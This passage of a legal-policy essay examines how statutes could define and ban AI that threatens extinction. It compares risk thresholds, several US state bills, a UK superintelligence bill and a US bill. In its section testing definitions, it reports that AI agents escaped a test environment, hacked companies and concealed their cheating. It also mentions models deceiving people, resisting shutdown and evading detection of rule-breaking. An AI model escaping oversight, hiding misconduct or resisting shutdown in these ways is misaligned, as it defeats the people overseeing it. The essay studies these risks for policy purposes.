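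These figures concern AI as a whole. The test clause punishes the development of a particular system, so a court would need to know the risk from that system. The table below gives rough estimates of the risk per system, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the years and over 50 large models a year.

| Group | Risk from all AI | Above 1 in 100? | Share of one model | Above 1 in 1,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
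| Worried participants, 2023 | 20% | Yes | 58 in a million | Yes |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Yes | 10 in a million | Yes |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | Yes | 8 in a million | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | No | 0.98 in a million | No, just |
| Sceptical participants, 2023 | 0.12% | No | 0.3 in a million | No |

The top three groups put the risk from AI as a whole above 1 in 100, and the other two put it below. A single model's risk is below 1 in 100 on every group's estimate, so a clause with that cut-off would apply to nobody. Even the sceptics put the risk from AI as a whole far above one in a million, but the groups split again over whether a single model exceeds that cut-off. On the superforecasters' estimate, the answer depends on how many models the companies build. If they built 40 a year instead of 50, each model's share of the risk would rise to 1.2 in a million and the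 developer would be guilty.

An even split between models is unrealistic, because nearly all the danger probably comes from a few of the most capable systems. If the worried participants are right and five systems account equally for the whole 20%, each accounts for about 4%, which is above even the higher cut-off. But the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant's model is one of the five, and a survey about AI in general is not evidence of that.

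A defence lawyer could also challenge the estimates because the groups were not all asked about the same outcome. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, while the AI Impacts question included permanent disempowerment, and the 2023 discussions included a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Wording affected the answers even within one survey. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the same outcome from any AI cause.

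The choice of average also affects the estimate. In the 100-year version of the question, the median was 5% but the mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers.

The estimates have also changed little over time. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, an informal poll gave a median 5% chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. In 2016, AI researchers gave a median 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. The answer in 2023 was again 5%, after years of enormous progress in AI. The questions differed, so this could be a coincidence. It could also mean that people say "5%" when they think something is unlikely but worth worrying about. All these surveys came before the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

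Discussion does not seem to close the gap either. Over the weeks of argument in 2023, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. If expert witnesses from both groups testified, the jury would hear estimates that differed by a factor of more than 150. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so if the legal cut-off lay between the two estimates, the defendant should nearly always win.

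Regulators use numerical risk limits in other fields. American aviation rules accept a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems only if its chance is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work with that figure because they have decades of records on how often pumps, sensors and engines fail, and can combine these into an estimate for the aircraft. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape human control, so a numerical limit in the statute would seem more precise than it was, and the outcome of a case would depend on which expert the jury believed.

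### Weighing the risk against the benefit

American legislators have so far preferred to set the threshold with adjectives, chiefly "unreasonable" and "material". Both let a court consider how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is.

In negligence cases, a risk is unreasonable, and the defendant at fault, if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of taking precautions, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Judge Learned Hand set out this formula in 1947. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and a court values each life at $10 million, a little below the figures that American agencies use. The expected number of deaths is 8,200, so *PL* is $82 billion. The developer would have to take any precaution that cost less than that, including cancelling the model if its benefits were worth less. At 1 in 100, *PL* is $820 trillion, several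 times the world's annual output, and no benefit could plausibly justify the release.

So "unreasonable" does roughly what a ban's supporters want, provided the court accepts some probability to put into the formula. But the word also lets the developer argue that the benefits are huge. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, would build this argument into federal law by defining acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation by reference to a frontier model's "anticipated benefits". The company selling a model is usually the best-informed witness on its benefits, but it is hardly neutral. Supporters of a total ban would also object that the benefits go largely to the company and its customers, while everyone bears the risk.

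"Material" has a similar history in securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude. If a court applied this test to AI, even a remote chance of extinction might be material because the magnitude is so great. But the test governs what companies must disclose, and it is easier to justify making a company disclose a remote danger than imprisoning its engineers for creating one.

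### California replaces extinction with casualties

State AI laws set thresholds in casualties or dollars of damage, and none requires proof of a risk of extinction. California's *SB 1047*, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first prominent attempt. It barred developers from using a covered model or making it available to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The bill exempted use for training or reasonable evaluation.

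The bill's definition of critical harm covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

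SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk applied to using and releasing a model. A company that trained an extremely dangerous system and only ran tests on it would not have broken this ban, although the bill did require safeguards before training. The test clause forbids developing such a system, so copying SB 1047's ban would produce a much weaker law.

SB 1047 also excluded some harms caused by information that is "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible", as quoted in *Guide to SB 1047*. One suggestion in the guide is to exempt anything that a human expert could provide, perhaps only for cyberattacks, while still forbidding models to design new viruses. An extinction ban needs to treat such exemptions carefully, because every fact needed to build a weapon may be public, and the danger may lie in a system that can put the facts together.

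In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He argued that any regulation should be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems behave.

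Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said that leading AI researchers had helped shape it and that it was absurd to suggest it lacked an empirical basis. He added that, because of the veto, companies building extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Newsom's point about size is fair, since a small model trained on the right data could be dangerous. But it can't have been decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a threshold of training compute and puts most duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The biggest change was in what the law required of companies. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes how Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and the new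 bill was meant to turn their recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers into law.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the wording that other states have since copied. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

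- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to report on new models, and to tell the state about serious incidents. It does not forbid anyone to build or release a model that poses such a risk. A company that truthfully disclosed a 10% chance of catastrophe and followed its own framework could release the model without breaking these rules.

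The duty to follow the framework implicitly creates a limited ban. If a company promises in its published framework not to release a model above a certain level of danger, releasing one anyway breaks the law. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the promise as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### How New York lost its ban

The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting, with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for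 a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court for an injunction.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this ban under the heading "Strict Liability", which is accurate in that the text doesn't require intention, knowledge or negligence. But the developer has a good deal of room to argue over the word "unreasonable", since careful precautions can make a risk reasonable.

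Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the bill's breadth. She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text and kept several provisions of the original. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticised the original for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

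The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the original article and replaces it with one that has California's definition of catastrophic risk and California's disclosure duties. It drops the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk, lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and removes the mention of injunctions from the section on violations.

The amendments lowered the number of casualties from 100 to just over 50, but that number now triggers only paperwork requirements, so the act is less strict than the lower number suggests. The amendments also changed the meaning of "deploy". In the 2025 text, it included a company's own use of its model, except for development, testing and legal compliance. It now means making the model available to someone else. A developer must still assess and report catastrophic risks from internal use, which matters because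 a system that escapes control might do so before anyone outside the company has access.

The new act includes a registration requirement that is worded like a ban on development. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but does not have to show that the model is safe. A company could therefore comply while building exactly what the test clause is meant to forbid.

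### Illinois adds auditors

The Illinois General Assembly followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same "foreseeable and material risk" standard and the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The act also bars large developers from developing a frontier model without a disclosure statement.

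The act's main addition is an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditors must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act's transparency rules, including its own safety framework, but they don't have to decide whether the model is too dangerous to exist. The act's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, openly preferred regulation to a ban. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that at the signing he compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, where government had responded "not by banning the technology" but by building safeguards. That comparison works for harms that leave people time to learn from accidents and improve the safety rules, which nobody could do after an extinction.

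The five texts compare as follows.

| Text | Risk words | Casualties or damage | Does it forbid dangerous models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "unreasonable risk" | Mass casualties, or $500 million for some harms | Yes, using or releasing them |
| California SB 53 (2025) | "foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | No, disclosure |
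| RAISE Act, June 2025 | "unreasonable risk" | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | Yes, deploying them |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | "foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | No, disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | "foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | No, disclosure and audits |

The two texts with "unreasonable risk" contained bans, and both met resistance from a governor. The three that survived use "foreseeable and material risk" and require disclosure. None of the five gives a probability. These cases are too few to show that a ban can't get past a governor, and the governors had several objections. But nobody has tested the California definition as the basis of a prohibition. The "foreseeable and material" wording determines what a company has to write about, and companies can tolerate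 vagueness there more easily than in a rule that could send someone to prison.

### Are fifty deaths a good stand-in for extinction?

A sensible argument for the low figure is that a system that could kill everyone could almost certainly kill 50 people, so a law about 50 deaths covers nearly all the extinction risk. Prosecutors could also use evidence from real accidents, attacks and experiments.

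This threshold also covers harms far smaller than extinction. A model that helped someone make nerve gas could kill several hundred people in a railway station, which would be horrible but would not bring humanity closer to extinction. The dollar figure is even easier to reach. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world without any AI attack, and one estimate put the losses of large American companies at over $5 billion. A ban on every system with a material risk of causing $1 billion in damage through hacking could cover a large part of the existing AI industry.

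The two standards are far apart. A system with a 1 in 164 million chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll as one that is certain to kill 50 people. A legislature that cares only about expected deaths should treat them alike, but few people would, and criminal courts certainly would not. A case over the second system would be easy to prosecute, but no expert could reliably tell the first system's risk from zero.

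A prosecutor who proved that an AI posed a serious risk of a smaller disaster, such as one that kills 50 people, would also have proved almost nothing about extinction. For wars and terrorist attacks, the chance that an event is at least *k* times some starting size is roughly *k* raised to a negative power. Aaron Clauset and other researchers have estimated that power at about −0.5 for deaths in wars and −1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. Going from 50 deaths to 8.2 billion makes *k* equal to 164 million. About one in 13,000 events that kill at least 50 people would then kill everybody if they followed the curve for wars, and about one in 300 billion if they followed the curve for terrorism. Neither curve was meant to be extended that far, and an AI that resists human control might not follow either of them.

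The low threshold also misses some of what supporters of a ban fear. The California definition requires a "single incident", which fits an engineered plague better than a gradual loss of control over decades. A permanent takeover without deaths or property damage would not count, because the definition covers "evading the control" of the developer only if the evasion leads to the required casualties or damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful federal military system, however dangerous.

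These faults are tolerable in a disclosure law, where reporting too many risks only takes up some staff time. A ban with long prison sentences needs a threshold much higher than 50 deaths, one closer to extinction that a court can still apply. One million deaths would be reasonable, because it exceeds the toll of nearly all accidents and terrorist attacks but is low enough that a court need not consider whether some people would survive in bunkers. The ban would still cover a model that could help start a severe pandemic without endangering the species, but most legislators would probably accept that.

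With a harm of that size, the drafter can replace "threatens" in the test clause with a defined phrase:

> A system "creates a catastrophic danger" if training or running it creates a substantial and unjustified risk that it will cause, or materially contribute to, the deaths of at least one million people. It is no defence that another person would have created the same risk.

"Substantial" excludes one-in-a-billion risks, and "unjustified" lets the court weigh precautions and benefits. Criminal courts already apply similar words to reckless drivers and careless hunters, but jurors lack the common experience of advanced AI that they have of cars and guns. Experts may also have little evidence about a system that nobody has run yet, so a ban that relied on this phrase alone would be hard to enforce before the system was finished.

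## Defining the banned system by what it could do

A drafter can ban systems with certain capabilities and leave extinction out of the definition. The state would then have to prove what a system can do or would be able to do. It would not have to prove that the system would probably cause extinction, or settle whether organic life counts as extinct if bacteria survive. The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill takes this approach, and the full draft behind it, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, does not contain the word "extinction". The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mentions the destruction of humanity only as one thing a banned system might be capable of.

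This brings back the capability reading of "threatens", which leaves out how well anyone is guarding the system.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

A definition of superintelligence usually depends on a definition of AI. New York's A 3356 defines AI as software that performs "functions traditionally requiring human intelligence". This covers spreadsheets, because adding up a payroll used to require a clerk, and it also covers chess apps and satnavs. Yet the word "traditionally" may exclude some very advanced systems. Nobody ever steered the plasma in a fusion reactor by hand, so a defendant could argue that a system built to do this performs no function that traditionally required human intelligence. That argument would probably fail for a general-purpose model, which also writes letters and does arithmetic.

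Philippine legislators had similar difficulties. In an article republished by the UP College of Law (2024), the law professor Emerson Bañez criticised a bill that defined AI as machines "programmed to think like humans", pointing out that modern systems get their human-like behaviour from vast training data as well as from programming. Another bill put automation under the same rules as AI, and defined automation so broadly that it could include washing machines.

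Clause 2 of the UK draft covers any system that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or to its surroundings "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers", without comparing the system with people. This includes language models, because their developers train them and then find out what they do, but not spreadsheets, which follow rules that programmers wrote. Written evidence published by UK Parliament recommends a similar criterion, "behaviour emerges from training rather than explicit specification", because it excludes many so-called AI systems that pose no extra threat.

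Clause 2 is still very broad. It covers a spam filter that learns from its mistakes and, because the draft does not limit "system" to software, arguably an engineered bacterium that evolves in the laboratory. Building an "AI system" is not in itself an offence, which limits the effect of this breadth. The draft's development offence covers work that is meant to produce or assist a superintelligence, as clause 3 defines it, or that recklessly risks doing so, even if nobody ever finishes one. A separate offence, automating AI research, carries the same penalties and does not require the prosecution to show that anyone was building a superintelligence. But the draft would also require ministers to set safety precautions for anyone developing AI systems, and the breadth of clause 2 would matter a good deal there.

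### Clause 3 of the UK bill

Clause 3 of ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* covers, in substance, any AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security by overcoming the people who protect it. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the same document. It published the bill on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Alex Sobel introduced it in the Commons the next day.

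The clause begins with a system that "can cause" damage, so it requires neither a bad intention nor any minimum probability. It bans even an obedient system that has the ability. But ability depends on circumstances. A model on a disconnected server can do nothing to the army, while a thousand copies with internet access and a large budget might do a lot. The draft does not specify which circumstances a court should consider, or whether it should assume that the safeguards are working, so the developer's lawyers would describe the model in a locked data centre and the prosecution would describe a stolen copy.

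The damage must be "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom", which the draft does not define. British courts tend to leave such questions to ministers. In *Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords treated the interests of national security as largely a matter for the government to judge. But that was a deportation case, and a jury deciding whether to convict an engineer could hardly defer to a minister in the same way. The threshold is also far below extinction. Exposing a network of British agents abroad might well seriously damage national security, though it would kill few people.

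The words "because of its capabilities to" limit the clause to damage that comes from the system's ability to overcome the authorities. Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at designing viruses but bad at everything else. Someone could use it to start a plague that kills everybody, but the danger would come from the virus, and the model itself might be unable to outwit the police. A prosecutor could argue that a plague makes the police ineffective by killing them, which is true but strains the wording. ControlAI's draft deals with weapons design separately, as a skill that leads towards superintelligence, so the gap in the bill as a whole is smaller than the gap in clause 3.

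To meet the definition, a system must be able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. These verbs differ greatly in strength. An AI that neutralises the armed forces or displaces the government has won a war or carried out a coup. Subverting an institution means corrupting it from within, for example by blackmailing officials or altering their records. Circumventing the police only means evading them, as ordinary burglars do. Since the verbs are alternatives, a prosecutor would naturally pick the easiest to prove. The phrase "serious damage" then has to exclude all the minor cases, such as an app that warns drivers about speed cameras.

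The definition lists four authorities: the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and police forces. It omits Parliament, the courts, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Bank of England and the companies that run the power grid. A system that could falsify election results or block every court order would be covered only if it could also overcome one of the four. A drafter could close the most serious gaps by adding Parliament and the courts.

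The list also omits the system's own developer. An AI can escape from the company that built it without getting around the police or the army, which makes a large difference when the clause is applied to the accidents of 2026.

The definition barely changed between the draft and the bill. Both Out-Law News and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quote the bill's wording as "its capability to", where the draft has "its capabilities to". The singular makes it slightly harder to argue that a system needs all five abilities, though the word "or" should already have ruled out that reading.

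### The kill-switch amendment

Sobel had tried a different definition earlier in 2026, when he proposed an amendment to the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which reached the House of Lords in June. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the amendment would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, and they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not.

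ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight ...".

The drafter used "and" here, so a system must be able to do all three. A system that could take over Britain without disturbing other countries would arguably fall outside the definition. "Upend international stability" is also very vague, even compared with clause 3.

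The amendment does have one phrase that clause 3 lacks, "escape human oversight", which covers a system that escapes its developer's control as well as one that outwits the state. But the word "autonomously" narrows the amendment by excluding systems that a person directs. Clause 3 omits that word, so it would cover an AI that helped a general seize power. This is an improvement, because a coup that used AI could be permanent whether or not a human had started it.

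A loose definition does less harm in an emergency power than in a criminal offence. If a minister wrongly decides that a system is superintelligent, the company loses some business while it challenges the decision in court. But under ControlAI's draft, someone wrongly convicted of building such a system could be imprisoned for life.

### The two American tests

The US bill bans a system that meets either of two tests. One concerns how intelligent the system is compared with people, and the other whether it could take power from them. The sponsors have published the bill's text, but the wording below comes from their summaries. Their definition changed during September 2026. The table compares the summary by Sanders and Casar that accompanied the 3 September announcement with their 23 September release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*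 reproduces.

| Element | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that need changes | Covered if someone can "easily" modify them to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Power over people | Able to plan and execute the "disempowerment of humanity" | Able to "destroy or disempower humanity" |
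| Example given | "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | "overthrowing" the federal government |

The September changes mostly narrow the ban. Dropping "undermining" from the example was sensible. It was a particularly bad word for a criminal statute, because a newspaper that exposes corruption can undermine a government. The one clear addition is "destroy", which covers extinction directly. The Associated Press, which received the bill before publication, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that to be banned, a system must be able to "plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment. Under that wording, a model that could only write the plan would be legal.

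The intelligence test still doesn't specify which humans the court should compare a model with. Suppose the court accepts a list of 20 domains, from contract law to chemistry. A model beats the average adult in 18 of them, the average professional in 12 and the best living expert in four. "Most domains" means at least 11, so the model is illegal on the first two comparisons and legal on the third. The result also depends on how the list is drawn up. Dividing mathematics into five domains and combining all of medicine into one would make a model that is better at proofs than at diagnosis more likely to fall under the ban.

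The intelligence test also doesn't require a system to be dangerous. In a post quoted by Axios, Sanders described superintelligence as "smarter than any human" and able to operate beyond human control. His bill's first test, as summarised, sets a lower standard of intelligence and leaves out control. It would ban a system that outperformed people at most kinds of research, even if the system did exactly as its operators asked and had no connection to the outside world. Supporters of a ban might well want that, since they doubt that such a system would stay obedient. But prosecutors would be proving that the system was intelligent without having to show that it was dangerous, and the legislature would have to be willing to punish people on that basis.

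The power test is closer to the real worry, but it oddly lists overthrowing the federal government as a way of disempowering humanity. A defendant might argue that an AI able to take over the United States could leave some 190 other countries in charge of their own affairs. The word "including" probably defeats this argument, but the drafter would do better to make the overthrow of a government a separate ground.

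### Trying the definitions on the systems of 2026

Drafters can test these definitions against a real incident. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. Axios reported that the agents were looking for answers to an assignment, and that they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that it broke their instructions. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later found that the agents had also accessed four other public services.

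The agents escaped human control for a time, but clause 3 would probably not cover them on this evidence, because their victims were private companies and none of the four British authorities lost anything. A prosecutor could use the attack to show that the agents were good at hacking and concealment, but would still need to connect those skills to the army, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition in the kill-switch amendment fits no better, because the agents escaped oversight but did not upend international stability.

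A swarm also makes it harder to identify the "system". Mondaq describes the attackers as a combination of OpenAI's models. If each agent counts as a separate system, perhaps none is very dangerous. But a company could accidentally create a banned system by running too many legal ones at once if the whole swarm counts as one. A drafter should specify that copies and models working together count as a single system.

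The other incidents are weaker evidence because they show little about whether the models could resist being stopped. Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations from test environments that should have had no internet access. Mondaq attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests, not to any attempt by the models to escape. Meta reported a similar accident. These cases do show that the models could hack real targets, which is relevant to all the definitions.

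Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a harder case for clause 3. Computer Weekly reported Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of security vulnerabilities, some unnoticed for years. If one of these were in a Ministry of Defence network, the model could arguably "circumvent" or "subvert" the armed forces and cause serious damage. Clause 3 does not require the model to act alone, so it could apply even if a human operator chose the target. The same ability helps the ministry repair its network, but the clause has no exception for that. Read literally, the clause might therefore make a system already in use illegal.

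OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best example for the intelligence test. OpenAI released it on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI equal to humans at most mental work. That day's summary of the bill banned systems that "match" human performance, so a prosecutor could have cited Brockman's remark as evidence against OpenAI. Under the later wording, the prosecutor would need evidence that Astra exceeds human performance in most domains, and an executive's remark at a product launch is far too weak to show that.

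The table applies three of the definitions to these systems and to two hypothetical ones. The classifications are rough, since no court has considered any of this wording.

| System | UK clause 3 | Kill-switch amendment | US bill, 23 September wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns | No | No | No |
| Agents that hacked Hugging Face | Probably not | No | Probably not on the attack alone |
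| Claude Mythos | Arguable | Probably not | Depends on the choice of domains |
| GPT-6 Astra | Arguable if its hacking skills are strong enough | Probably not | Depends on the choice of domains |
| Obedient, isolated system better than people at most research | Depends on whether isolation counts | Probably not | Yes, if research makes up most domains |
| Model that can only design lethal viruses | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable, as a system able to "destroy" humanity |

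Many entries in this table are "arguable", mostly those for systems that people already use. The model that can only design lethal viruses falls outside the British definition, and there is a reasonable argument that it falls outside the American one too, because it could not carry out the killing itself.

### Who could prove it

In Britain, the obvious witness is the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It has the expertise, but its work depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. ControlAI's draft would help by giving inspectors the power to demand access to a system and test it.

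Even with access to a model, evaluators can't safely test whether it could overthrow a government. They can measure whether it breaks into a replica of a government network, but an expert witness would have to infer the larger ability from smaller ones such as hacking, persuasion and managing money. The defence would call another expert to dispute that inference, on the grounds that real governments notice when their networks fail and send people to disconnect the machines.

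The best evidence under clause 3 might also be secret. To prove that a model could neutralise the armed forces, the prosecution would have to explain how it could defeat them. The people who could explain this are Ministry of Defence staff, who would be reluctant to discuss it in front of the defendant's engineers. A judge can close a courtroom to the public, but a fair trial still requires the defence to see enough of the case to answer it.

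Test results may also be misleading. Research by the institute, summarised by Mondaq, suggests that "cheating", where a model acts outside its task or breaks the rules it was given, could become harder to detect as models become more capable. A good result would then be weaker evidence of safety for an advanced model than for a simple one, and a developer who relied on it in good faith might be wrong.

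The intelligence test is the easier of the two American tests to prove, because researchers already compare models with people on examinations, programming tasks and scientific problems. The remaining disputes would be ordinary subjects for expert evidence, such as whether a test score reflects performance in a real job and whether the court has the right list of domains. Unfortunately, the intelligence test also has the weaker connection to extinction.

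A drafter who wants to keep to the danger can repair clause 3 as follows:

> "Banned system" means an AI system, or a group of AI systems working together, that could, with or without a person's direction, prevent a national government from controlling its armed forces, police, courts or essential services for more than thirty days. A court must assume that the system's safeguards have failed and that it has the tools and computing power its developer could reasonably supply.

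This definition removes the word "circumvent", specifies what a court should assume when judging what the system could do, and covers a swarm. The thirty-day period is arbitrary, chosen to exclude a bad power cut. The definition does not cover the virus designer, so an act would need the earlier "catastrophic danger" clause as an alternative ground. Nobody can test directly whether a system could defeat a government, so a court would still have to infer that ability from tests of smaller skills.

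### Objections and replies

British ministers have come close to treating superintelligence as too uncertain to legislate about. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a site that republishes parliamentary records, records that Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about it, although the government had to take the possibility seriously. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked how the science department defined loss of control over AI. He began his answer with the risk of models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", a phrase that also covers ordinary software faults.

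Clause 3 partly answers this objection. It needs no theory of intelligence, because it defines the system by the damage it could do, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out. The objection is stronger against the American intelligence test, because "human cognitive performance" has no agreed scale.

The sponsors have also described their bill inconsistently. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quoted a statement from Sanders's office that included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those to be outlawed. But according to the summary issued with the same announcement, the new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. A company could then repair a model that resisted being switched off, whereas the statement would require the company to destroy it.

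Critics of the US bill mostly say that it covers too much. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who has long called for regulation, wanted an AI agency and was open to a pause lasting years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed a permanent ban by one country alone and thought the proposal "clearly goes too far". He wrote on 3 September, when the summary still banned systems that only matched human ability. The later wording addresses some of the concern about breadth, but the ban is still permanent.

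Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors do argue in their release that existing models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. The objection is strongest against a separate part of the bill, which bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that these include the ability to deceive humans. Many chatbots have already done so. The objection is weaker against the definition of superintelligence, because a model can hack and deceive without exceeding people in most domains.

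In reply to the worry about useful AI, Casar said the bill would not pause every system, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Sobel drew a sharper distinction, telling the Commons that AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine but that a superintelligent system would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool. In PoliticsHome he argued that such a system would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If he is right, a country that bans superintelligence gives up no useful technology, because nobody could have used it. This argument depends on his claim that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. The American intelligence test would ban even a controllable one.

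Some employees of the leading laboratories supported the US bill. The Associated Press quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Other safety campaigners were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

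President Trump rejected the whole idea. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted him as promising to "only encourage superintelligence". Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". Trump also announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If that usage spreads, an American drafter will need to avoid the word or define it carefully, since ordinary readers could take a ban on "superintelligence" to mean a ban on all AI.

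### Where the two bills stand

The UK government refused to back Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but he did not, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government has also rejected a kill switch.

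The Commons business and science committee has proposed an alternative that relies less on a definition in the statute. It wants a regulator that can pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a system's release, while ministers decide which risks society should accept. A regulator can change its rules more easily than Parliament can as the technology changes. But somebody still has to write those rules, and the first of the ten weaknesses the committee listed in British safeguards is the lack of definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds.

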